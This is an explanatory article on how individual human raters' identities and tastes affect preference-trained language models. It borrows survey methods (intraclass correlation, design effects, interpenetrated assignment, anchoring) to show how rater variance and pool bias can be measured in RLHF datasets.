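# Measuring how individual raters' identities affect the behaviour of preference-trained models

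## Raters, preference labels and what a rater effect is

A large language model first acquires its abilities by learning to predict text, and developers then adjust its behaviour with further training. Some of this training relies on raters (also called annotators or labelers), who compare two of the model's answers and record which is better. Each of these records is a preference label. Preference training is any method that adjusts a model toward the answers raters preferred, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Two careful raters can read the same pair of answers and choose differently. A rater effect is the part of a judgement that depends on which rater made it.

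### From a click to a changed model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to reply to a rude email, and the model produces one short answer and one long one. A rater sees both and clicks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert describes scales of five and eight points in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. The chapter adds that developers commonly reduce the result to a binary signal before training. This discards how strongly the rater felt. The rater typically works for a data vendor, under detailed instructions that the vendor and developer have agreed on.

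OpenAI described the remaining steps for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair became a training example. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so all 36 pairs from a ranking could reflect one person's taste.

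Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but still train on human preference data. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, extends almost all of his analysis of raters to these methods. AI models can also produce preference labels, but a rater effect can enter directly only through the human labels. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models as unknown.

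### The Bradley–Terry model and the missing index

The usual link between rewards and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B on prompt x depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training searches for the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the loss to be minimised as

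L(θ) = Σ log(1 + exp(−[r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)]))

where θ stands for the reward model's parameters and the sum runs over triples: a prompt x, the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. The vendor's file may well hold a fourth entry, an identifier i for the rater. The formula has no place for it. Each rater may have a reward function r_i of their own, but training fits a single r to everybody's labels at once.

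In the rude email example, suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer the short answer and 40 always prefer the long one. In a second group of 100, each rater chooses the short answer with probability 0.6. If both groups return 60 votes for the short answer, the loss is identical, and so is the fitted reward gap, log(60/40) or about 0.41. The reward gap therefore can't be used to tell lasting disagreement between raters from random variation in each rater's choices. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying assumption as one of interchangeable annotators, whose conflicting labels are noisy readings of a common truth.

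*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) offers another reading of the same formula, in which each annotator's choice is deterministic and the randomness comes from the annotators' differing biases. This reading seems to suit questions of taste better, and it implies that the reward gap describes the pool of raters as much as it describes the answers. If a different pool split 40 to 60 on the same answers, the gap would be −0.41.

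With three or more answers the make-up of the pool matters in a less obvious way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats the annotator's identity as "hidden context" and proves that the standard loss aggregates over it by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats B in a direct contest, 60 to 40. Yet A's average against its two rivals is 60%, while B's is 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model puts B on top. If the first group made up 70% of the pool instead, A would average 70% and B 65%, and A would win. Ten percentage points of hiring have changed the answer that training favours. (The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model free to give each answer any score, so real systems follow it only approximately.)

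OpenAI's InstructGPT team found one kind of clustering in its labels. Comparisons from a single ranking were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted when it trained on them separately, so the team kept all pairs from one prompt together in a batch. This does not address any correlation between labels that the same rater gave on different prompts.

Some versions of the Bradley–Terry model include the rater. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes one in which rater u prefers item i to item j with probability σ(γ_u(s_i − s_j)), where γ_u measures how sharply that rater's choices follow the scores. All raters share the same scores s, so the model can represent differences in how reliable raters are, but very little of the difference in what they want. A rater with a consistent minority taste would look much like a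 careless one. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the actual mix of tastes, and rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

### Rater variance, pool bias and transmission

The question "Do raters matter?" combines three questions that need different data. One example of a rater's taste is the extra reward they attach to a longer answer, whose size for rater i is t_i.

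Rater variance is the spread of t_i across raters. Pool bias is the average of t_i among the raters hired minus its average among the people the model should serve. Transmission is how much a difference in the labels changes the trained model's behaviour.

A pool can have high rater variance and no bias if its members disagree in the same proportions as the public. If they all agree with one another but not with the public, the pool has almost no variance and a large bias. Hiring more raters in the same way reduces the random error that variance causes, but not the bias. Suppose t_i has a standard deviation of 1 and a developer draws 40 raters at random, each with the same workload. Their average will typically differ from the population's by about 1/√40, or 0.16. With 4,000 raters, the typical difference falls to 0.016. A bias of 0.5 from recruiting on one platform in two countries would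 stay at 0.5 with either number of raters.

InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI had picked them partly for agreement with its own researchers, and Coyne reports a soft cut-off of 75%. This kind of screening lowers rater variance and raises the agreement rate, but it may well increase pool bias. The agreement rate can't measure that bias because it only compares raters within the pool.

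Transmission needs separate treatment because training does not pass differences between raters on to the model in proportion. Halpern and colleagues describe an idealised end point of RLHF in which the final probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and a larger β means harder optimisation against the reward. If the short and long email replies start out equally likely, with the reward gap of 0.41 from the 60–40 pool, the trained model gives the short reply 60% of the time at β = 1, matching the split in the pool, and 98% of the time at β = 10.

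Distortion can begin earlier, in the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair of responses that splits raters 60–40 should receive a reward gap of 0.41, and a pair that splits them 95–5 should receive a gap of 2.9. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave disputed pairs gaps similar to those of pairs with high agreement, even after training on every annotator's label. A real difference between raters may also fail to show up in the outputs, because the starting model, the choice of prompts and the penalty on drift all shape the result. Large variance between raters in the labels is therefore not by itself evidence about the model's behaviour.

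### The comparison with survey interviewers

Survey researchers have studied a similar problem since at least the early 1960s. In face-to-face and telephone surveys, a limited number of interviewers collect all the answers, and people's answers can depend on who interviews them. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) divides the resulting errors into variance and bias. Variance arises because interviewers ask the questions differently, which makes answers collected by the same interviewer resemble each other. An average of these answers is therefore less precise than an average of the same number of independent answers, and the factor by which its variance grows is called the design effect. Bias can arise from interviewers' fixed characteristics, such as sex, race or age.

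Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues (2019), in *Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys*, make a slightly different distinction, closer to the terms used here. Interviewer bias occurs when all interviewers push answers in the same undesired direction, and interviewer variance occurs when they push answers by different amounts. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues explain that most research concerns variance because measuring bias usually requires a true value, which researchers rarely have. An exception is when students overstate their grades to an interviewer, because a university can look the grades up.

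The structure of interviewer effects fits raters well, because a rater handles many items, as an interviewer handles many respondents, and labels from one rater resemble each other. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that insights from survey methodology can improve training and feedback data. Slides by Eckman, Kern and colleagues, in *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, list "annotator effects" in labelling in the same position as interviewer effects in a list of survey errors.

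But a labelling task has only a rater, whereas a survey has both an interviewer and a respondent. An ideal interviewer would not influence the answers, so standardized interviewing has interviewers read each question exactly as written, record the answer as given, and follow up without leading. A rater who had no influence on the labels would tell the developer nothing, because the email replies contain no opinions for the rater to collect. The rater is therefore also the respondent. Teaching slides for Eckman's *AAPOR short course 2026* (American Association for Public Opinion Research) treat annotators as respondents and count those missing from the pool as a coverage error, as a survey would count missing respondents.

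Part of any rater effect is therefore the opinion the developer paid the rater to give. Another part comes from fatigue, misreading, or what *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) classes as non-attitudes, which are answers with no settled view behind them. Methods designed to measure interviewer effects estimate the two parts together and cannot separate them.

Strict guidelines make raters more alike by replacing their own opinions with those of whoever wrote the guidelines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the model was aligned to the preferences of OpenAI's researchers as well as the raters', because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases.

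### Whose judgement the labels should represent

Whether a rater effect is an error depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to settle a question because they represent the public, as a small legislature would.

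Suppose half the raters call a joke harmful. If their job is to extend the designers' judgement, half of them are wrong and need retraining, and the interviewer comparison holds almost perfectly. If they are evidence about community opinion, the even split is the finding, and a majority vote would discard it. If they have authority, the split is a tied vote, and its legitimacy depends on whether the developer selected the voters fairly. Coyne wants raters chosen for closeness to the designers in the first case and a representative pool in the last. A representative pool is also the default for community opinion. For questions of fact, Coyne would put expertise first, and would want a range of backgrounds where people outside a group might overlook a harm to it.

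Developers rarely state which role they want raters to play. Coyne points out that an instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves a rater unsure whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or community standards. This ambiguity is a measurement problem as well as an ethical one. Pool bias is the gap between the rater pool's average judgement and that of a reference population, so it is undefined until someone specifies that population. After that, pool bias is in one respect easier to study than interviewer bias, because the missing "true value" is other people's judgement, which researchers can sample.

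### Public datasets that record who judged

As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers released all its human preference data along with how they collected it. Research on rater effects relies instead on a few public datasets that link each judgement to a person.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. In late 2023, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Each score is linked to the participant's pseudonymous identifier and detailed profile. Participants had no guidelines on what makes a good answer. They also wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two people's scores may come from what they asked.

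DICES-350 avoids that difficulty. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 raters in the United States each judge the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and kept 104 of the raters after a quality check. The data include each rater's gender, age group and race or ethnicity. The labels are safety ratings, not choices between answers. The researchers deliberately describe differences among raters as diversity, where others would call them bias.

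In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 raters each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The dataset includes the raters' demographics and psychological measures such as moral values and empathy. The raters judged users' requests, most of them borderline, and saw no model answers.

The Community Alignment dataset comes closest to real preference training. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose the best of four answers, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The team prompted a model to write answers that reflect diverse values, because ordinary sampling tends to produce four answers with similar outlooks. Raters can disagree only over differences they are shown,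 so rater variance in this dataset may be higher than if the same people had judged a company's usual answer pairs.

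## Measuring the size of rater effects: intraclass correlation and design effect

Once a dataset records who gave each label, a researcher can calculate how much more alike two labels are when they come from the same rater. Survey researchers express this as the intraclass correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho):

ρ = variance between raters / (variance between raters + variance within raters)

If ρ is 0, knowing who gave a label does not help predict it. If ρ is 1, each rater gives only one label, whatever the item, so a hundred labels from one person contain no more information than the first. Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* gives the same definition for interviewers. It adds that estimates from real data are sometimes negative, and that researchers usually treat these as zero.

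### From ρ to the effective sample size

Suppose k raters each give m labels, and each label has variance σ². Labels from different raters are independent, while two labels from the same rater have covariance ρσ². The sum of one rater's labels contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. If the labels were independent, the variance would be mσ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It also multiplies the variance of the average of all km labels. The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect.

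Margins of error grow with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 makes a confidence interval twice as wide. For texts that cluster by author, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a design effect of 1.5 makes the interval about 22.5% wider.

Even a small correlation matters when each rater gives many labels, because the formula multiplies ρ by the workload. As the number of labels per rater, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, where k is the number of raters. With 40 raters and a ρ of 0.04, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,000, however many labels they produce.

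The design effect accounts only for chance in which raters were hired, so it does not include pool bias, which 40 other raters from the same source would share.

### What surveys found

*The anchoring method*, a paper published by Statistics Canada, gives 35 interviews per interviewer and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.03 as typical values. With these values, the design effect is 1 + 34 × 0.03, or about 2, so interviewers roughly double the variance of an average.

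Many surveys have lower correlations. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* (Groves and Magilavy, 1986) averaged ρ over 25 to 55 questions in each of nine surveys and found averages from 0.002 to 0.02. At 50 interviews per interviewer, these averages give design effects between 1.10 and 1.98. Groves and Magilavy used averages because single values of ρ were unstable with only 30 to 40 interviewers per survey. OpenAI's InstructGPT had about 40 raters, so an estimate of ρ for one feature of its labels would probably have been as unstable.

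Individual questions vary much more than these averages. Olson and colleagues report ρ values from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. *The anchoring method* cites a ρ of around 0.30 for some biometric measures, which means a design effect of about 15 at 50 interviews per interviewer.

In the same paper, Elliott and West found that interviewer effects in the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a US telephone health survey, inflated the variance of some state-level averages, such as self-rated health, by a factor of 10 or more. They found no evidence that any substantial proportion of the more than 1,000 papers using these data had accounted for these effects. The factor may be too high, because respondents were not randomly assigned to interviewers and the analysis used simple estimators.

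It is less clear which questions are most vulnerable. Groves and Magilavy saw little difference between factual and attitude questions. Stefkovics, Batiz and colleagues, however, compared 29,330 values of ρ, from 984 questions and 28 countries, in ten waves of the European Social Survey. They found that attitude questions were especially prone to interviewer effects, as were questions late in the interview and those with showcards (printed lists of possible answers). Their abstract appears in *New publication by Ádám Stefkovics, Anna Sára Ligeti et al* (2025), an announcement by the Hungarian research group RECENS. Their study is much larger, but it covers face-to-face interviews, not telephone calls.

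A preference label is closer to an attitude than to a fact, and the rater is also the respondent. Both are reasons to expect ρ to be higher among raters than among interviewers, but neither provides an estimate of its value.

### Recoding preference labels

A click on the left-hand answer has no fixed meaning, unlike a survey answer such as "my health is good", because the left-hand answer changes from pair to pair. Suppose a rater picks the longer of two answers 80% of the time, and the software randomises which one appears on the left. The rater clicks left on 80% of the pairs with the longer answer on the left and on 20% of the others, which averages to 50%. A rater who prefers short answers would also average 50%. So the share of left clicks shows only position bias, a habit of favouring one side of the screen. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*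 (2016) uses left and right click counts to identify annotators with a position bias when comparing images of people by age.

To study taste, the researcher has to recode each label to show whether the chosen answer has more of some feature than the rejected one. For length, the outcome is 1 if the rater chose the longer answer and 0 otherwise. Each feature then has its own ρ. The same raters could differ widely over length but hardly at all over politeness.

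An average of 55% on the recoded outcome does not prove that raters prefer length itself, since they may choose longer answers because those answers are more accurate. The spread between raters is easier to interpret if pairs were randomly assigned to raters. Even then, raters may differ over something that tends to accompany length, such as detail.

A yes-or-no outcome also doesn't record how much longer the longer answer was. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) measures the difference in characters and how much of each answer's content is missing from the other, then estimates how an answer's chance of winning changes with each measure.

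Some features of an answer, such as how far it agrees with the user, have to be judged. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score this agreement. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%, and about 70% of pairs were ties.

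The near-even split in Community Alignment could mean that raters are indifferent to agreement, or that two groups with opposite preferences cancel each other out. The figures pool all the raters, so, like the reward gap in the email example, they can't separate these explanations. Splitting the result by rater would show which is right.

### A worked example

Suppose raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between raters. (These are hypothetical figures.) The variance between raters is 0.10², or 0.01. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 0.55 is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Therefore

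ρ = 0.01 / 0.2475 ≈ 0.04

According to Zhang and colleagues, the median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, each a choice among four answers. If the researcher compares each chosen answer with one of the other three, picked at random, the design effect is 1 + 66 × 0.0404, or about 3.7.

These raters differ a good deal, even though ρ is only 0.04. If their rates follow a bell curve, about one rater in six chooses the longer answer more than 65% of the time, and another one in six less than 45% of the time. ρ is low because a single choice between two answers is very noisy.

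For a pool of 40 such raters making 67 comparisons each, the standard error of the pool's average is 1.8 percentage points, but treating the labels as independent would give 1.0. With 1,000 comparisons each, the correct standard error falls only to 1.6, while the one that assumes independence falls to 0.25. The extra labels make the measurements of these 40 people more precise but provide almost no information about who else the developer might have hired.

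The design effect also changes how many judgements a study needs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a study needs 2.63/δ² judgements for a 90% chance of detecting that a preference rate differs from 50%, where δ is the rate's distance from one half. Detecting a rate of 55% requires about 1,050 judgements if they are independent. With a design effect of 3.7, it requires about 3,900, or 58 raters making 67 judgements each.

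The raw spread of raters' averages overstates how much raters differ, because some of it is due to chance. If every rater had the same 55% preference, their observed rates over 67 comparisons would still vary with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The standard deviation would be about 11 points over 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM. A researcher has to subtract this chance variation before calculating ρ, and when the observed spread is smaller than chance alone would produce, the estimate of ρ is negative.

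The table applies a ρ of 0.04 to three datasets, using the counts that Zhang and colleagues report and assuming equal workloads.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Mean workload | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 1.7 | 16,100 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 3.6 | 65,700 |
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | 60 | 2,800 |

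HH-RLHF has six times as many comparisons as PRISM, but if its ρ were 0.04, its effective sample size for estimating raters' average preference would be about a sixth of PRISM's. The true ρ could be higher or lower, and outsiders cannot check because the public version does not show which rater gave which label.

### Unequal workloads

The formula with a single m holds when every rater gives the same number of labels. If rater i gives mᵢ labels, the number of ordered pairs of labels that share a rater is Σmᵢ(mᵢ − 1), and the same derivation leads to

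design effect = 1 + (m* − 1)ρ, where m* = Σmᵢ² / Σmᵢ

The quantity m* is the expected number of labels given by the rater of a randomly chosen label. Raters who gave more labels are more likely to be picked this way, so m* is always at least as large as the mean number of labels per rater.

If half the raters make 17 comparisons and half make 117, the mean is still 67, but m* is 104 and the design effect in the example rises from 3.7 to 5.2. The design effects in the table are therefore minimums for a ρ of 0.04.

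The standard reward-model loss is a sum over labels, so a rater with 117 comparisons has about seven times the weight of one with 17. Giving every rater equal weight would avoid this, but the result would describe the typical rater rather than the dataset.

### Has anyone measured ρ among preference raters?

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a July paper mainly about raters' working conditions, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write that the correlation among RLHF annotators "has not been directly measured", a statement that remains in the 30 September version. They mean a slightly different correlation, between raters who share a vendor or region and give one label each. With groups of 200 and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, they calculate that 1,000 raters would provide as much information as about 48 independent ones.

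Both kinds of clustering can occur together. *The anchoring method* gives an approximate formula for interviewers within geographic areas, which also fits raters within vendors. For J raters per vendor with m labels each, the design effect is

1 + ρ_vendor(Jm − 1) + ρ_rater(m − 1)

With 200 raters per vendor and 67 labels per rater, a vendor correlation of only 0.001 would add about 13 to the design effect, compared with 2.7 from individual raters in the example above. A developer that uses two or three vendors would have very little data to estimate that correlation.

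Two more recent papers come closer to measuring rater effects. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had produced for a set of sentences. Annotator identity accounted for 29.1% of the random variance, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last depending on which annotator was removed. Three people are far too few to estimate how much annotators in general differ. One person can also rate everything more generously than another, but that difference cancels out when each person compares two answers, so the figure for preference pairs could be much lower.

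*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) uses pairwise votes. Annotators compared stories by reasoning models with stories by base models, and the researchers recoded each vote as whether it favoured the reasoning model. They fitted 18 statistical models, one for each combination of models compared and quality judged. In 12 of them, votes varied more between annotators than between story pairs. In six of the 18, the estimated variation between story pairs was exactly zero, which often means there were too few data to estimate it, so the count of 12 may exaggerate the annotators' share of the variation. For overall preference, the correlation between votes on the same story pair was only 0.030.

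This is direct evidence of rater variance in pairwise preferences. However, the raters were evaluating finished models, and they were judging fiction, where tastes may differ more than they do over a reply to a rude email. No ρ appears to have been published for the raters in a preference-training dataset, although Community Alignment contains the rater identities and repeated judgements needed to estimate it.

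## Assigning items to raters so that their effects can be separated

An estimate of ρ can be badly wrong if the raters judged different kinds of items. Suppose a vendor has two teams of equal size, and all the raters have the same tastes. One team judges only answers to coding questions, where raters choose the longer answer 65% of the time. The other judges only casual conversation, where raters choose it 45% of the time. The raters' averages then have a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as in the worked example above, so the formula again gives a ρ of 0.04, even though the true rater variance is zero.

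Survey researchers prevent this error with interpenetrated assignment, which means giving each interviewer a random share of the cases.

### Why random assignment works

Fienberg and Tanur (1987), in *Experimental and Sampling Structures*, trace the method to the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who used it in a survey of factory workers' economic conditions. He divided an industrial area into five subareas, drew five independent random samples in each, and had each of five interviewers work in all five subareas. Each interviewer's results gave a separate estimate for the whole area, so any differences between the estimates beyond chance had to come from the interviewers. If each interviewer had covered only one subarea, nobody could have told a poor subarea from an interviewer who recorded low incomes.

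The same reasoning applies to raters. If each rater judges m randomly chosen items, then

variance of the raters' averages = σ_b² + σ_w² / m

where σ_b² is the rater variance and σ_w² is the variance among one rater's own labels. Subtracting the chance term σ_w²/m, as before, leaves σ_b². Without random assignment, the right-hand side gains another term, σ_q², for differences between the raters' queues of items. In the two-team example, σ_b² is 0 and σ_q² is 0.01, but the labels alone reveal only their sum. The error can also go the other way. If raters who like long answers mostly receive pairs in which the long answer is poor, their taste and their items partly cancel out, and the estimate is too low.

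*The anchoring method* compares random assignment of cases to the randomisation of patients in a clinical trial. The paper calls the correlation that comes from non-random assignment "spurious", because the assignment does not change anyone's answer. Someone who mistakes this correlation for a real interviewer effect will report confidence intervals that are too wide, and may retrain interviewers whose results differ only because of where they work.

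It is hard to guess in advance how much of the clustering is spurious. In most face-to-face surveys, one interviewer covers one neighbourhood, so the two effects can't be separated. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating interviewer and sampling-point effects*, had competing survey firms each send an interviewer to the same German neighbourhoods, with the addresses divided at random. They compared 264 interviewers, two in each of 132 neighbourhoods, on 118 survey items, many of them about fear of crime. On average, interviewers accounted for 77% of the combined variance due to interviewers and neighbourhoods. For home ownership, nearly all of this variance came from the neighbourhood. For distance to the nearest train station, about two thirds came from the interviewer, even though the distance seems like a simple fact about the neighbourhood.

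### How preference collection breaks random assignment

Some routing is unavoidable, since a rater who reads only French cannot judge answers in Hindi. Managers of HIV surveys in seven African countries likewise matched interviewers to areas by language, and *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* warns that they may also have sent high-performing interviewers to difficult areas. A vendor that reserves its best raters for hard prompts would similarly make rater effects hard to separate from prompt difficulty, and the dataset might not show that it had done so.

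A developer can still assign items at random within each language or skill group. The developer can then estimate how much Hindi-speaking raters vary, for example, but not how Hindi speakers as a group differ from French speakers, because the two groups judge different text. Translation partly solves this. In a survey separate from the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues showed each of 15,000 people in five countries a random 20 of the same 60 prompts, with the prompts and answers professionally translated. Any two participants shared about seven prompts on average, whatever their language.

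Routing by skill also makes it hard to tell a careless rater from one with difficult work. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four annotators attempted web tasks, and their first-attempt success rates ranged from 60% to 89%. The annotators did not necessarily work on the same websites or difficulty levels, so the range reflects an unknown mix of skill and difficulty.

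Letting raters choose their own tasks is probably worse than having the vendor route tasks to them. A rater who enjoys long, detailed essays may pick prompts that call for them, and the taste under study then determines which items that rater sees. A vendor can record its own routing rules, but it is unlikely to know why a rater skipped a task.

Raters in PRISM wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial, which balanced the type of conversation but not the topic. They sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that some were significantly more common among some identity groups, although people of varied backgrounds contributed to every topic. The answers also depended on the rater, because after the opening prompt participants saw only answers from the model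 they had scored highest. A participant who preferred a chatty model would then compare only chatty answers for the rest of the conversation.

### Full crossing, fixed batches and partial overlap

Random assignment is enough to estimate rater variance even if only one person judges each item. But finding out whether most people would judge an item the same way or be divided over it requires several raters to judge that item.

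In a fully crossed design such as DICES-350, every rater judges every item, so the difference between two raters' averages cannot come from the items, even by chance. The data also show which conversations divided the raters. They can't show whether an unusual rating reflects a firm opinion about that conversation or a slip, because that requires the same person to rate it twice. Full crossing is also expensive, since having 123 raters judge 350 conversations took 43,050 ratings. A developer who wants a model to learn from tens of thousands of varied prompts could not afford to have every rater judge all of them.

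Fixed batches are a cheaper design, used in the Stanford toxicity dataset of 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch. Within a batch, the comparison between raters is as fair as in DICES-350, and pooling thousands of batches should give a good estimate of rater variance if raters joined batches at random. If a batch went to whoever was online at that hour, its raters may resemble one another, which would make the estimate too low. Raters from different batches are harder to compare, because when one batch receives harsher ratings than another, either its comments or its raters could be responsible.

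Partial random overlap avoids this by giving each rater a different random selection of items, with some items going to several people. Two raters who share no items can then be compared through others who share items with both. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read answers before choosing one, comes close to this design. It had three people judge each preference pair and gave each person ten pairs, chosen pseudo-randomly so that everyone had a similar amount to read. With only ten labels, though, chance moves a person's rate of choosing the longer answer by about 16 percentage points. Such data can show how much raters differ in general, but very little about any one of them.

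In *Separating Interviewer and Area Effects Using a Cross-Classified Multilevel Logistic Model*, Vassallo, Durrant and Smith (2016) tested how much overlap is enough by simulating surveys in which interviewers worked in varying numbers of areas. About three areas per interviewer were enough to separate the two effects, and more areas added little. Because these simulated assignments were perfectly regular, unlike real ones, *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* repeated the exercise with the actual assignments from the European Social Survey, where the average number of areas per interviewer ranged from 1.4 in Germany to 17.4 in Albania. The estimates of the interviewer and area variances had little bias in every country. But bias is an average over 1,000 simulated surveys, so the estimate from any single survey could still be well off.

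If raters and batches behave like interviewers and areas, a developer with fixed batches could fix most of the problem by giving each rater three random batches instead of one. A planned rotation would distribute the batches more evenly. Fienberg and Tanur describe how a US school survey, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, did this in its 1983 redesign. The old design divided 165 exercises into five booklets of 33 and gave each pupil one booklet. The new design divided the exercises into 15 blocks of 11 and combined the blocks into 35 booklets, so that every pair of blocks appeared together in at least one booklet. Each booklet contained three blocks, so pupils still received 33 exercises.

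A developer may not need to randomise every assignment. *Optimal Estimation of Interviewer Effects for Binary Response Variables through Partial Interpenetration* shows how to save money by estimating interviewer effects from a sample of the interviewers. A developer could similarly assign items at random to only a sample of raters and keep its existing routing for the rest.

### What batches do to a significance test

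Ignoring who gave each label can make a comparison between two models look more certain than it is. Pandita and colleagues measured this in May 2026 with three bootstrap schemes. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new datasets from an existing one, with replacement, to see how much a result varies. The crossed scheme draws a set of items and a set of raters, then uses every drawn rater's label for every drawn item, so it needs a dataset in which every rater labelled every item, such as DICES-350. The item-by-item scheme draws raters separately for each item from the people who judged it, which ignores that the same person judged many items. The batch scheme draws batches of items, then items within each batch, then raters from the group that judged that batch.

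The researchers simulated two models. Model A's answers were a fresh draw of human labels, and model B's were the same but with a fixed share scrambled, so a good test should show that A is better. On the toxicity data, with 30% of B's answers scrambled, the item-by-item scheme needed 500 labels to find a significant difference in accuracy, and the batch scheme needed 2,500. With 20% scrambled, the item-by-item scheme needed 1,000 labels and the batch scheme needed 5,000.

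The factor of five is imprecise because Pandita and colleagues tried only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 labels. With 30% scrambled, the true threshold lies between 250 and 500 under the item-by-item scheme and between 1,000 and 2,500 under the batch scheme, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 10. Some of the increase may also come from differences between the batches' comments rather than their raters, since the batch scheme resamples both.

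On DICES-350, the crossed and item-by-item schemes both needed 5,000 labels when the measure was accuracy, but the p-value was 0.045 with the crossed scheme and 0.019 with the item-by-item scheme. Pandita and colleagues recommend collecting more ratings per item. Their results support this for measures that compare the whole spread of ratings, but for accuracy on the toxicity data, it was best to spend the budget on single ratings of as many comments as possible. They did not test partial overlap, and note that their schemes might need changes to handle it.

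### Anchoring: a repair for data without random assignment

Researchers cannot randomise assignment in a dataset that has already been collected. A common remedy is to add control variables, such as the respondent's age, to the statistical model. Unless the researcher centres these variables first, adding them changes the quantity being estimated, because the model's baseline becomes the average for a respondent whose control variables are all zero. The anchoring method estimates interviewer variance without this change.

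An anchor is a variable that interviewers cannot influence but that correlates with the answer of interest. If the answer is how healthy people feel, age could be an anchor. For respondent j of interviewer i, the model is

y_ijk = μ_k + I(k = 2) b_i + ε_ijk

where k = 1 refers to the anchor and k = 2 to the answer. The term I(k = 2) equals 1 for the answer and 0 for the anchor, so only the answer can contain an interviewer effect b_i. The two ε terms for the same respondent may be correlated. If an interviewer's respondents are unusually old and report poor health, that correlation accounts for some of the poor health, and only the remainder counts towards b_i.

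The researcher picks an anchor, arranges the data with two rows per respondent, fits the model with ordinary multilevel software, and reads off the variance of b_i. If there are several anchors, a regression first combines them into one prediction of the answer. *The anchoring method* combines age, gender, race and education in this way to predict self-rated health.

The method fails if interviewers affect the anchor, for instance because respondents adjust their answers for an interviewer they like. It also works poorly if the anchor correlates weakly with the answer, and it cannot remove differences between interviewers' cases that the anchor does not capture. According to the paper, anchoring does not replace random assignment, and a clean estimate may be impossible without a good anchor.

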